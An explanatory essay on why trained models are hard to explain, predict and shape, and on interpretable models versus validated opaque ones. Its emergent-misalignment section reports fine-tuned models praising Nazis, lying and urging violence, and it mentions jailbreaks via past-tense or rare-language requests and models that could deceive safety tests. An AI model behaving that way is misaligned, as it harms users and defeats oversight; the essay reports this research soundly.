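# Incomplete understanding of machine-learning models and the case for assessing whole systems

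## What engineers know and do not know about a trained model

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output, such as a photograph into a label, a loan application into a risk score, or a question into a paragraph of text. Engineers choose the function's general shape, collect examples, and run a procedure called training, which adjusts the function until its outputs fit the examples. They do not write the function's rules themselves, so they can describe every step of making a model and still be unable to say why it gave a particular answer, or what it will do with an input unlike those they tried. This is usually called opacity, the lack of an account of a model's workings that would let people explain and predict its outputs. Computer scientists, philosophers and safety engineers disagree about how much opacity matters and what anyone should do before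 using an opaque model where mistakes have serious consequences.

### How training sets the weights

Suppose a bank wants to score the risk that an applicant will not repay a loan. A very simple model is a formula with three coefficients (the numbers here are invented):

risk = 0.5 − 0.05 × income + 0.15 × missed payments

Income is in tens of thousands, so an applicant who earns 40,000 and has missed two payments scores 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6. Now suppose this person did default, which makes the right answer 1. The training program computes the error, often as the square of the difference (here 0.16), and works out how the error would change if each coefficient rose slightly. It then moves every coefficient a little way in the direction that shrinks the error:

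new coefficient = old coefficient − step size × slope of the error

With a step size of 0.01, the three coefficients become 0.508, −0.018 and 0.166, and the same applicant now scores about 0.77. After many passes over the records of thousands of past borrowers, the coefficients settle at values that fit those records about as well as a formula of this form can, so how much a missed payment counts is a result of the fitting and was not decided by anyone at the bank.

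A neural network learns in the same way, with far more numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another through connections of adjustable strength (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). These strengths are called weights, and large general-purpose models have billions or trillions of them. Developers typically start by training a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. They then refine it by training it further on chosen examples (fine-tuning) or by rewarding the outputs they want (reinforcement learning).

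Engineers know a good deal about a trained model. According to the philosopher Carlos Zednik in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), they choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the examples. They do not choose the final values of its weights, and to that extent they do not decide how the model solves its problem. Zednik sees this as a drawback but also as an advantage, because training can produce subtle solutions that a programmer would be unlikely to think of.

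The three-coefficient formula is easy to interpret. Each extra 10,000 of income lowers the score by 0.05 for every applicant. Anyone can also predict where the formula will fail before it does. For example, an applicant who earns 400,000 and has missed two payments would score −1.2, which is not a possible value for a risk.

Compare one unit of a network, again with invented numbers:

h = the larger of 0 and (missed payments − 0.5 × income + 1)

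risk = 0.2 + 0.3 × h

For the applicant with two missed payments and an income of 40,000, h is 1 and the risk is 0.5. A raise to 50,000 lowers the risk to 0.35. For an applicant with the same income and no missed payments, the sum in brackets is negative, so h is 0 and the raise does not change the risk. The effect of the −0.5 weight on income therefore depends on the rest of the applicant's file.

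A person can work through the calculations of a single unit in a neural network by hand. When thousands of units are arranged in layers, each taking its input from the layer before, every multiplication can still be inspected, but the individual weights don't explain the network's output. Zednik judges that the interactions within such a network make it almost impossible to understand or predict how it transforms an input, even for someone who has all the values. He adds that many networks learn abstract features that do not correspond to individual weights, so inspecting a single weight would not reveal them.

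### Three gaps

An engineer who has all of a model's weights may still be unable to explain why it produced a given output, or to predict what it will do with other inputs or what a change in training will teach it. People often treat these three problems as one, "the black box problem", though progress on one need not bring progress on the others.

Bengio and colleagues write that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a specific output, partly because a network spreads information across many units. Methods for looking inside a network exist, but they rely on large simplifying assumptions. Zednik retells an old story, probably apocryphal, about a network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy tanks in photographs. The network classified those photographs correctly, but it relied only on the weather, because the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine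 and the enemy tanks under cloud.

Engineers can also fail to predict when a model will go wrong. The tank network, for example, would have failed on the first cloudy day with friendly tanks nearby. In *Algorithmic Robustness*, Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues (2023) report that operators can find it extremely difficult to forecast which changes in a task or its surroundings will hurt performance. Performance can fall sharply after a change that looks incidental, while the outputs stay as confident as before. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers could get a harmful request past a language model's safety training by putting it in the past tense. Jensen and colleagues note that conventional software can be opaque and brittle too, so the difference is one of degree. Testing helps engineers predict how a model will handle inputs that resemble the tests, but good scores carry over to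 real use only imperfectly.

People can predict a model's output without being able to explain it. For example, a clerk who has watched a model score ten thousand ordinary applications can probably guess the next score but may have no idea how the model arrives at it.

The remaining gap concerns the effects of training. An engineer who adds examples of some behaviour expects the model to learn that behaviour, but it is much harder to predict what else the model will learn. An experiment on insecure computer code demonstrated this most clearly.

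### Emergent misalignment

In a study reported in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The users in these examples had not asked for flawed code, and the answers gave no warning of it. When the team then asked the model about things unrelated to programming, it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, according to a follow-up paper, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). None of this was in the training data. A comparison model trained on secure code showed no such change. The team used the term emergent misalignment for broadly harmful behaviour that results from training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour.

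The rate depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the original study's 20% rate came from eight questions the original researchers picked afterward because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. The lower figure is fairer to quote, though it is still high for a model fine-tuned only on sloppy code.

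Researchers at OpenAI soon found the effect outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and the model became broadly misaligned every time. When a user needed money quickly, the version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. Rewarding a different model for incorrect answers during reinforcement learning had a similar effect. However, most of this training data was synthetic, and with human-written data the effect appeared only under narrower conditions.

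Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest replication, with more than a million responses, and confirmed the effect in GPT-4o. They also tested 12 open models, whose weights anyone can download. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion weights, showed the effect consistently when the training was repeated with a different random seed. Three others showed it in one run but not the other. The researchers asked models to finish neutral sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 answered "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described tracking the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

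Other results are mixed on whether only very large models are at risk. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a fall in alignment after insecure-code training in all four model families tested, and the two of known size are large. But Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found harmful answers in models of 14 to 32 billion weights. Their results may differ from Schreiber and Goldstein's partly because the two studies measured the effect differently. Li and colleagues kept only prompts that lend themselves to a harmful answer, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein used neutral prompts and required a statistically significant difference from a model trained on secure code.

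Developers seem able to undo or avoid the damage easily. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment with about 200 harmless examples. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that the models learned the coding skill before they became misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the skill.

Dubiński and colleagues give reason for caution about such repairs. They trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to the usual questions were misaligned. The rate rose to 25% when they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the original training data. With only 20% insecure code, the rate under that instruction was 22.3%. After further training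 on as many as 10,000 harmless examples, code-like cues could still bring out misalignment. A clean result on standard questions, including the one after 200 examples, therefore does not establish that the model has lost the unwanted behavior. Early stopping may not remove it either. Under adversarial prompts, Schreiber and Goldstein's early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version.

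Li and colleagues present the strongest evidence against calling all this unpredictable. Before any fine-tuning, they recorded the model's internal activity on the training examples and on several hundred test prompts, and measured how far each prompt was from the centre of the training set. After fine-tuning, the prompts closest to that centre tended to draw the most harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset (−1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). Models without the fine-tuning showed almost no correlation. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activity recorded before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards.

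This is real progress on the third gap, but it is narrower than the title of Li and colleagues' paper suggests. They averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and displayed results from whichever layer of the network gave the best correlation, though they report a similar pattern across many layers. More importantly, they worked with datasets that other researchers had already shown to cause misalignment. Knowing where misalignment will appear is useful, but it is different from examining 6,000 pieces of insecure code in advance and foreseeing that a model trained on them would come to praise Nazis. The team that discovered this effect did not foresee it and, according to Li and colleagues, found it by accident. Researchers also disagree about the cause. Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to features inside the model that correspond to villainous characters, while Li and colleagues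 dispute that the model takes on a persona at all.

### Secrecy, inexperience and who is asking

Commercial secrecy causes another kind of ignorance, which looks like these gaps but has a different remedy. Companies often withhold their training data, internal test results and model weights. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from the gaps in scientific understanding, and point out that it would remain even if science closed those gaps. A law that forced every company to publish its weights would help outside researchers a good deal, but engineers would still have the same three questions. For example, the weights of DeepSeek-V3.1 are public, but nobody learned from reading them that insecure code would make the model violent; Schreiber and Goldstein had to train it to find out.

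The other is a user's lack of training. In Zednik's example of a loan-scoring program, a bank teller who does not know that dates of birth must be entered as year, month, day will get meaningless scores. A manual would fix that problem, but there is no manual for what the weights mean.

Zednik's larger point is that opacity is always relative to somebody. Building on work by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, he holds that a program is opaque to a person who lacks the facts that he or she would need to explain it, and people in different positions need different facts. He sorts their questions with a scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr devised for the study of vision and other mental abilities. For the loan program it comes out roughly like this:

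| Person | Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank teller who enters the data | What does it do? | Which inputs it takes, in what format, and which output to pass on |
| Employee who decides on the loan | Why? | That a score of 0.794 stands for a high financial risk |
| Regulator | Why? | Whether the program links a foreign birthplace to high risk |
| Applicant | Why? | Which facts, such as a low income, counted against the application |
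| Developer | How, and where? | Which internal steps lead from data to score, and which hardware carries them out |

Answering "why" here means connecting the program's behaviour to features of the world, such as incomes and birthplaces, and Zednik argues that this often does not require looking inside the program. An applicant who learns that a low income led to the rejection has the information needed to contest it. The same answer gives almost no help to a developer who must repair the program, because it does not identify which internal step to change. A demand for "explainable AI" is therefore incomplete until it specifies who is to receive the explanation. The scheme is less useful for the third gap, because it concerns a program that already exists, not what the next round of training would do to it.

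### What developers can and cannot predict

Bengio and colleagues write that developers "cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train new models", and cannot give robust, quantified assurances that a model will avoid specific harmful behaviours. Some things are fairly predictable. Using more computing power in training has continued to improve performance, and companies have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to data centres because they expect this to continue. But these forecasts concern the general level of ability. A forecast that the next model will be better at mathematics, for example, gives little guidance on how it will answer a lonely teenager. Even for general ability, Bengio and colleagues think that progress up to 2030 could slow, continue or accelerate.

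Engineers trace part of the difficulty to the training objective. Predicting the next word only partly coincides with giving people accurate help, so a model can do the first very well and still fall short on the second. Developers then add safety training, but it may not cover every kind of input. For example, a request in a language that was rare in the training data can sometimes get past it. Older safety-critical industries often require a product to meet a numerical reliability threshold, but nobody can yet put a number on the reliability of a general-purpose model.

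The assessment of techniques for explaining a model's outputs has changed slightly since May 2024. The interim edition of the same series, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), called them "severely limited", and the 2026 edition calls them unreliable.

### From the model to the system

People seldom use a model on its own. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and software that processes content. Such a system may also include a filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. Safety engineers define the system more broadly, to include the equipment, people, procedures and organisation that turn a model's outputs into effects. By that definition, the bank's loan system includes the teller, the employee who makes the decision, the rule about when that employee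 may overrule the score, and any appeal open to the applicant. A wrong score does harm only when the bank acts on it and nothing in the wider system catches the mistake.

Researchers and engineers have responded to the three gaps in three main ways. Some hold that people should understand a model, or choose one simple enough to understand, before they rely on it for serious decisions. Others hold that good performance in careful trials is enough to justify using a model, even if no one can explain it. A third group, with roots in safety engineering, would assess whether the whole system stays acceptably safe when the model is wrong.

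## The view that a model must be understood before it is relied on

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, and Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, both think that good test results are not enough reason to trust a model. Amodei wants researchers to learn to examine large neural networks from the inside before those networks become overwhelmingly powerful. Rudin wants people to stop using opaque models for serious decisions wherever a model simple enough to understand would work as well.

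### Amodei's argument about powerful models

Amodei made his case in an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Interpretability is research that tries to explain a model's outputs by what happens inside it. He begins with the fact that nobody programs a language model's abilities directly, and quotes his co-founder Chris Olah as saying that such systems "are grown more than they are built". A grower chooses a plant's species, water, light and trellis but cannot predict its exact shape.

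A model may therefore acquire tendencies that its developers neither intended nor know about. Amodei worries most that training could produce a model that deceives people or seeks power. He admits that this concern was largely theoretical when he wrote. Researchers had produced models that lied by training them in somewhat artificial ways, but he knew of no solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real-world conditions. He sympathised with both those who found the theory compelling and those who found it laughable.

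Testing a model for deception may not work, because a deceptive model would presumably give testers reassuring answers. Amodei compares such a test to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may reveal something but shouldn't be relied on. He sees a similar problem with jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safety training. Developers can discover a jailbreak only by trying it, so blocking a hundred of them gives little idea of how many remain. In finance or safety-critical work, a few bad mistakes can do great harm even if the model is nearly always right.

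Amodei concludes that developers need something like a brain scan for models that is highly likely to reveal a tendency to lie, a drive for power or a vulnerability to jailbreaks. He expects such scans to become a key part of how Anthropic tests its most capable models before release. He also wants developers to keep the scans separate from training, because a model trained to produce good scans might learn to look harmless without being harmless.

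Amodei's deadline comes from his forecast of AI progress. He thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and called it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". Anthropic said it aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei's own forecast was less ambitious. He would bet strongly on a reliable scan for very advanced models within five to ten years. Anthropic had found over 30 million concepts in one mid-sized model, and he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more.

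By Amodei's own estimates, the powerful models could arrive years before the scan. He supports controls on chip exports to China partly because a lead of a year or two would let democracies spend some of that time on interpretability. But he opposed a law requiring scans because it was not yet clear what such a law should require, and he describes interpretability as one safeguard among several. He does not go as far as the strict rule that nobody should rely on a model without understanding it.

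The strongest part of his argument is that good behaviour in tests cannot rule out bad behaviour elsewhere. The models that Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned on insecure code are a good example, because they did well on the standard questions but misbehaved on code-like prompts. However, the researchers found this misbehaviour with another behavioural test, because they had a good idea of which cue to try. A scan would add most when nobody has such an idea, but that is also when it is hardest to know what to look for.

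### Rudin's argument about decisions on people

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses models that are usually much smaller and that score defendants, patients and borrowers. For such decisions, Rudin recommends inherently interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation. She objects to the popular compromise of using an opaque model and adding an explanation afterwards, typically from a second, simpler model that imitates the first.

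A model that explains another model by imitating it cannot match it perfectly. If it did, the organisation could use the imitation instead of the original. If the two agree in 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10%, and a person who receives an explanation cannot tell whether theirs is one of the wrong ones. Even an imitation that matches almost every output can give the wrong reason for it.

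Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple formula to the scores, with race as one of its inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a formula that imitates the scores can use race even when COMPAS does not. She claims only that the formula could not establish that COMPAS uses race, and does not claim to know that COMPAS ignores it.

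An explanation can also be accurate but nearly useless. For image models, researchers often produce a heat map of the parts of a picture that most affected the output. Rudin shows two essentially identical maps for one photograph of a dog, one meant to explain why it might be a Siberian husky and the other why it might be a flute.

Her alternative to COMPAS came from a program called CORELS, which searched records from Broward County, Florida, for the list of rules with the lowest value of

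share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

The number λ sets the price of complexity. At 0.01, for example, the program adds a rule only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. This is the complete model it found:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
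3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information, but Rudin reports that the two models have similar rates of correct predictions and of both kinds of error on the Broward County data. The short list also leaves less room for typing mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. A judge can also see at once that the list leaves out how serious the current charge is. According to Rudin, COMPAS leaves this out too, but many judges may not know that.

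A readable model can still be unfair. The first rule predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, including those with no criminal record. But a defence lawyer can quickly find that rule and argue against it.

The comparison with COMPAS does not show that three rules can match a neural network, because COMPAS, though secret, is apparently not very complicated. Experts designed it without machine learning, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. Equal accuracy could also mean that both models are mediocre. The comparison does give courts a good reason not to pay for a secret score. Rudin also cites studies in which opaque and interpretable methods predicted reoffending about equally well, and these studies are more direct evidence for her claim.

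Rudin suggests that the law should forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Both proposals would still allow an opaque model that performs better. Rudin writes that in her work on health care, criminal justice, energy and credit, she has never found a high-stakes problem that needed an opaque model.

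### The pneumonia model that favoured asthma

The best-known case for readable models comes from a 1990s project that *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes. The project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one set of records, a network scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple formula with one weight for each fact about the patient. The score is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

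The researchers had also trained a less accurate model made of readable rules. One rule assigned a lower risk of death to pneumonia patients with a history of asthma. The pattern in the records was real, though any doctor would find it backward. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general.

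An example with invented numbers shows why an accuracy test could not catch the mistake. Suppose that 100 patients with asthma arrive and all receive intensive care. Five die, but 20 would have died without that care. A model that predicts a 5% risk matches these records. It also scores well on a held-out test, which uses records kept back from training, because those patients received intensive care too. If the hospital then treats 5% as low and sends the next 100 such patients home, 20 of them die. A model that correctly predicted a 20% risk without intensive care would have scored worse on the same test.

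Once the team knew about the asthma problem, they could have repaired the neural network, for example by removing asthma from its inputs and retraining it. They rejected the network because they did not know what else it had learned. If pregnant women had also received especially aggressive care, for instance, the network might recommend sending them home. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which had learned the same thing about asthma but could be corrected by changing one weight.

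Two decades later, Caruana and his colleagues trained a more flexible readable model on records of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. It is called a generalized additive model, and it adds up separate contributions:

risk score = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

The training program fits each f to the data as a curve, which a person can view as a graph. The model has a graph for each of 46 facts about the patient and a coloured map for each of ten pairs of facts. Each additional point in the total more than doubles the odds of death, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point.

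The asthma graph again showed a lower risk, as did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the 1990s team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these have the same cause as the asthma pattern, earlier and more intensive treatment, though they say this needs investigation. In a 2017 talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana said he believed that the old neural network had also learned about chest pain and heart disease. The rule-based model had no rules on these, so nobody had thought to check. This supports the 1990s decision better than the asthma rule does, because it suggests that the network did contain other dangerous patterns.

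Reading the graphs also revealed oddities in the data. The heart-rate graph was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because normal heart rates had been recorded as zero, leaving no values in that range.

A person who finds a bad graph can delete or redraw it. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes a tool for doing this, and uses it on a similar pneumonia model to smooth out a sudden jump in risk around age 86. But editing the graph isn't enough for a good repair. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests that the asthma effect would probably reverse if the data included a missing factor closely correlated with asthma. If that factor is intensive care, and almost every patient with asthma received it, the records contain little evidence of what happens to patients with asthma who don't receive it.

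Errors in a readable model can still be hard to spot. The asthma rule stood out because every doctor knows that asthma is dangerous for the lungs, but a false pattern that sounded plausible would probably have passed inspection. Caruana and his colleagues could not explain the jump at 86 and did not know whether it was real. They warn against reading any of the graphs as cause and effect. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) adds that, mathematically, different sets of curves can fit the data equally well, so a graph may not have a single correct reading. It recommends caution about calling such models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical work.

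### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and readability necessarily conflict. The 1990s team did face such a conflict, since they gave up a good deal of accuracy when they chose logistic regression. By 2015 it had almost disappeared on the hospital data. The table gives the results of Caruana and his colleagues for pneumonia and for a larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days:

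| Method | Readable? | Pneumonia deaths | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (trees added in sequence) | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The table does not include a neural network, but the one from the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia records, which would put it roughly level with the best additive model. The model in the last column is also hard to call "readable". It used 3,956 facts about each patient and had more than 4,000 graphs, too many to study one by one. The researchers instead showed the six graphs that mattered most for a given patient. For one patient with a 93% predicted chance of returning to the hospital, the factors shown included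 19 hospital stays in the past year. This helps explain one prediction, but it would not reveal a bad rule that applied to another patient.

Rudin hypothesizes that simple models often match complex ones in accuracy because many different models fit limited, noisy data almost equally well, and a large enough collection of good models probably includes a simple one. She also argues that readability can raise accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, but readable results helped the team find errors in the data, and fixing those errors improved performance significantly.

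Recent comparisons broadly support her for tables, in which each row is a case and each column a meaningful fact such as age or income. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, cite work by Kruschel and colleagues on additive models as strong evidence against a general trade-off. Their own study is the largest of its kind, with 16 readable methods on 216 datasets, but it compares these methods only with one another, so it cannot show whether an opaque model would have done better. Among the readable methods, additive models and short fitted equations usually performed best at predicting a quantity. No method was consistently best at sorting cases into two classes, and the properties of a dataset gave little guidance about which would be. Methods that search for very compact models also took much longer to train.

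Even on tables, readable models do not always match opaque ones. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models compete well with neural networks, especially on small datasets, but lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many variables acting together. An additive model with pairwise interactions can represent a drug that is dangerous only for old people, but not one that is dangerous only for old people with weak kidneys who also take a second drug. The same paper notes that boosted trees, the family that includes LogitBoost, generally beat deep neural networks on tables. A readable model that matches a neural network may therefore still be less accurate than the best opaque model. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* states that many interesting real problems are beyond inherently interpretable methods. For those problems, banning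 opaque models would reduce accuracy and, in medicine, might lead to deaths.

Images are harder because a single pixel means nothing on its own, so a short rule about one pixel's brightness would be easy to read but useless. Rudin accepts that deep networks have brought major gains here, and proposes building some readability into the network. She describes one that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. It labels a picture a clay-coloured sparrow because the head, throat and feathers resemble those of sparrows it has stored. It is about as accurate as the ordinary network it was built from. Unlike an explanation added afterwards, these comparisons are part of the calculation. But a neural network still computes the similarity, so a person can see which parts matched, though not why.

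Rudin's own discussion of X-rays also weakens her case against added explanations a little. Researchers found that a network was using the word "portable", printed on some images, which indicates the type of machine and not the patient's condition. She writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed this, which suggests that an imperfect explanation can be good enough to expose a gross error.

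### Language models trained to be readable

Nobody has a short list of rules that can answer open-ended questions in language, so Rudin's remedy is not available for the models that worry Amodei. As a compromise, some researchers have tried training neural networks in ways that make them easier to interpret.

At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, made transformers easier to interpret by removing most of their connections. After every training step they kept the largest weights and set the rest to zero, until only about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. They trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task they cut the model down to the smallest part that could still do it. These parts were about 16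 times smaller than in ordinary models of similar ability. The one for quotation marks had 12 units and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening mark, another registers which kind it is, and a later step copies that kind to the end.

Another task was to close nested lists with the right number of brackets. The researchers found that the model estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal from the open brackets across all the preceding text. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did go wrong on long lists. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. In this small example, understanding a mechanism let people foresee a failure, as supporters of the view expect.

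Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of equal ability, and they do not expect the method to produce readable versions of the most capable models. They chose the three tasks they studied most closely because these looked simple, and studying each one took a researcher about a day. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people could make sense of a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one at a time, far more than in ordinary networks.

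The company Guide Labs claims to have made language models readable with much less sacrifice than before. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights. In an ordinary model, the last step turns the network's internal summary of the text directly into a score for each possible word. Steerling first breaks that summary into named concepts, drawn from a library of more than 33,000, plus a remainder. Their contributions add up to the final score, so a user can see how much each concept contributed to a word's score and can turn a concept down without retraining the model.

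*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, notes that models which must pass everything through a fixed set of concepts often lose accuracy because the concepts leave out information the task requires. Steerling can pass that information through the remainder instead, but the information there is not labelled. Madsen and colleagues report that larger models rely on the remainder less.

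They also report that Steerling comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Since those models had more computing power, the gap can't be attributed to readability alone. A better test is their comparison of models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow as computing power increased. All these figures come from the developer, and Steerling, with 8 billion weights, is small compared with the largest models.

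Gao and his colleagues could follow a calculation from the first unit to the last, but only for very simple tasks. Steerling's exact accounting, by contrast, covers only what happens after the main network has run. A user might learn that a concept such as "medical risk" pushed the model towards a certain word, but not how the network detected that concept in the text.

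## The view that measured results are enough

Even Rudin's proposed laws would let a hospital use an opaque model that performed better than every readable one. Some philosophers see nothing to regret in that choice if the model has been thoroughly tested for its intended use and the results are good enough. Their main example is medicine, where doctors have long relied on treatments that nobody could explain.

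### London's argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London made this case in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and after half a century of using lithium, they are still uncertain why it stabilises mood. The evidence that these drugs helped patients did not depend on knowing how they worked.

London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. Engineers can explain why a bridge needs a beam of a certain thickness because they know nearly all the causes that matter. Doctors know far fewer of the causes of disease, and their explanations have often misled them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials disproved the theory. Researchers stopped another trial early because people at high risk of lung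 cancer were getting more cancer, and dying more often, if they took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval for any use.

London adds that doctors' own reasoning is fairly opaque. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses often goes beyond the trial evidence, and may be unable to say what the judgement is based on. Researchers can at least measure a model's accuracy on thousands of cases. He concludes that a general preference for simpler models would lead to more deaths wherever the opaque model was more accurate.

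He wants more evidence than an accuracy figure. He wants regulators to approve a model for particular decisions, much as they approve a drug for particular illnesses, and to discourage other uses. In his view, developers should test the model on several sets of data and look for conditions in which it fails. They should then compare it with standard care in a trial that follows patients forward in time and measures outcomes that matter to them, and keep auditing the model afterwards. The tests the 1990s pneumonia network passed would not have met this standard.

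London reads the pneumonia case differently from Caruana. In his view, the network correctly estimated what its data could show, which was how likely a patient was to die under the usual care. The mistake would have been to use that estimate to decide whether a patient needed the usual care at all. He concludes that hospitals should validate a model for the decision they intend to make with it.

This is true, but a trial might have missed the problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that sending 100 patients with asthma home causes 15 extra deaths, while better decisions about everyone else in the trial prevent 30. The trial would show 15 fewer deaths overall, and the hospital would adopt the model. Separate results for patients with asthma would reveal the harm, but somebody would have to think of asthma first. The 1990s team thought of asthma because they had read the rule.

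### Other ways to get what interpretability is for

Maya Krishnan, another philosopher, questions what people want when they ask for an interpretable model. In her 2020 paper *Against Interpretability*, as summarized by Pedeferri (2021), she argues that interpretability is usually a means to a further aim, and that there are often other ways to achieve that aim.

The regulator in Zednik's loan example wants to know whether the program penalises applicants for being born abroad. An auditor could submit a thousand applications twice, changing only the birthplace, and compare the scores. The auditor could also check whether foreign-born borrowers repaid their loans more often than their scores predicted. Neither test requires examining the program's weights. The second may reveal more than the weights would, since a program that isn't given applicants' birthplaces can still penalise foreign-born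 people through their postcodes.

The argument works best when people can specify what worries them. Caruana's colleagues rejected their neural network because of patterns they could not identify, so an audit for a specific problem would not have reassured them. Amodei's worry that models may be deceptive is specific, but he doubts that behavioural tests can settle it.

### Reliance on a reliable process

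Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, try to explain why good results can justify trust. They begin with an objection to explanations. Suppose a hospital adds a second program to explain the output of its skin-cancer model. A doctor who accepts the explanation has to trust the second program, which may be as opaque as the first, and a third program to explain the second would raise the same problem. The objection applies to explanations added afterwards, which Rudin also rejects, but not to her four-line list for predicting arrests, because the rules in that list are the model.

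Their alternative is computational reliabilism, which Durán had earlier developed with Nico Formanek for computer simulations. On this account, a doctor may believe a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. The central claim is an inequality:

P(next results trustworthy | process is reliable) > P(next results trustworthy | earlier results were lucky)

Two programs could each have recommended the right dose of chemotherapy for the last 50 patients, one because it is reliable and the other by luck. Their records would be identical, but a doctor would have reason to expect correct doses only from the reliable one.

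Durán and Jongsma offer four kinds of evidence for telling reliable programs from unreliable ones. Developers can compare a program's outputs with known solutions and experimental data. They can vary the model's assumptions to check whether a result is just a quirk of the model. They can also consider earlier successes and failures, and the judgement of experts. Durán and Jongsma give expert judgement the most weight in medicine, and they acknowledge that the list needs adjusting because it was designed for simulations.

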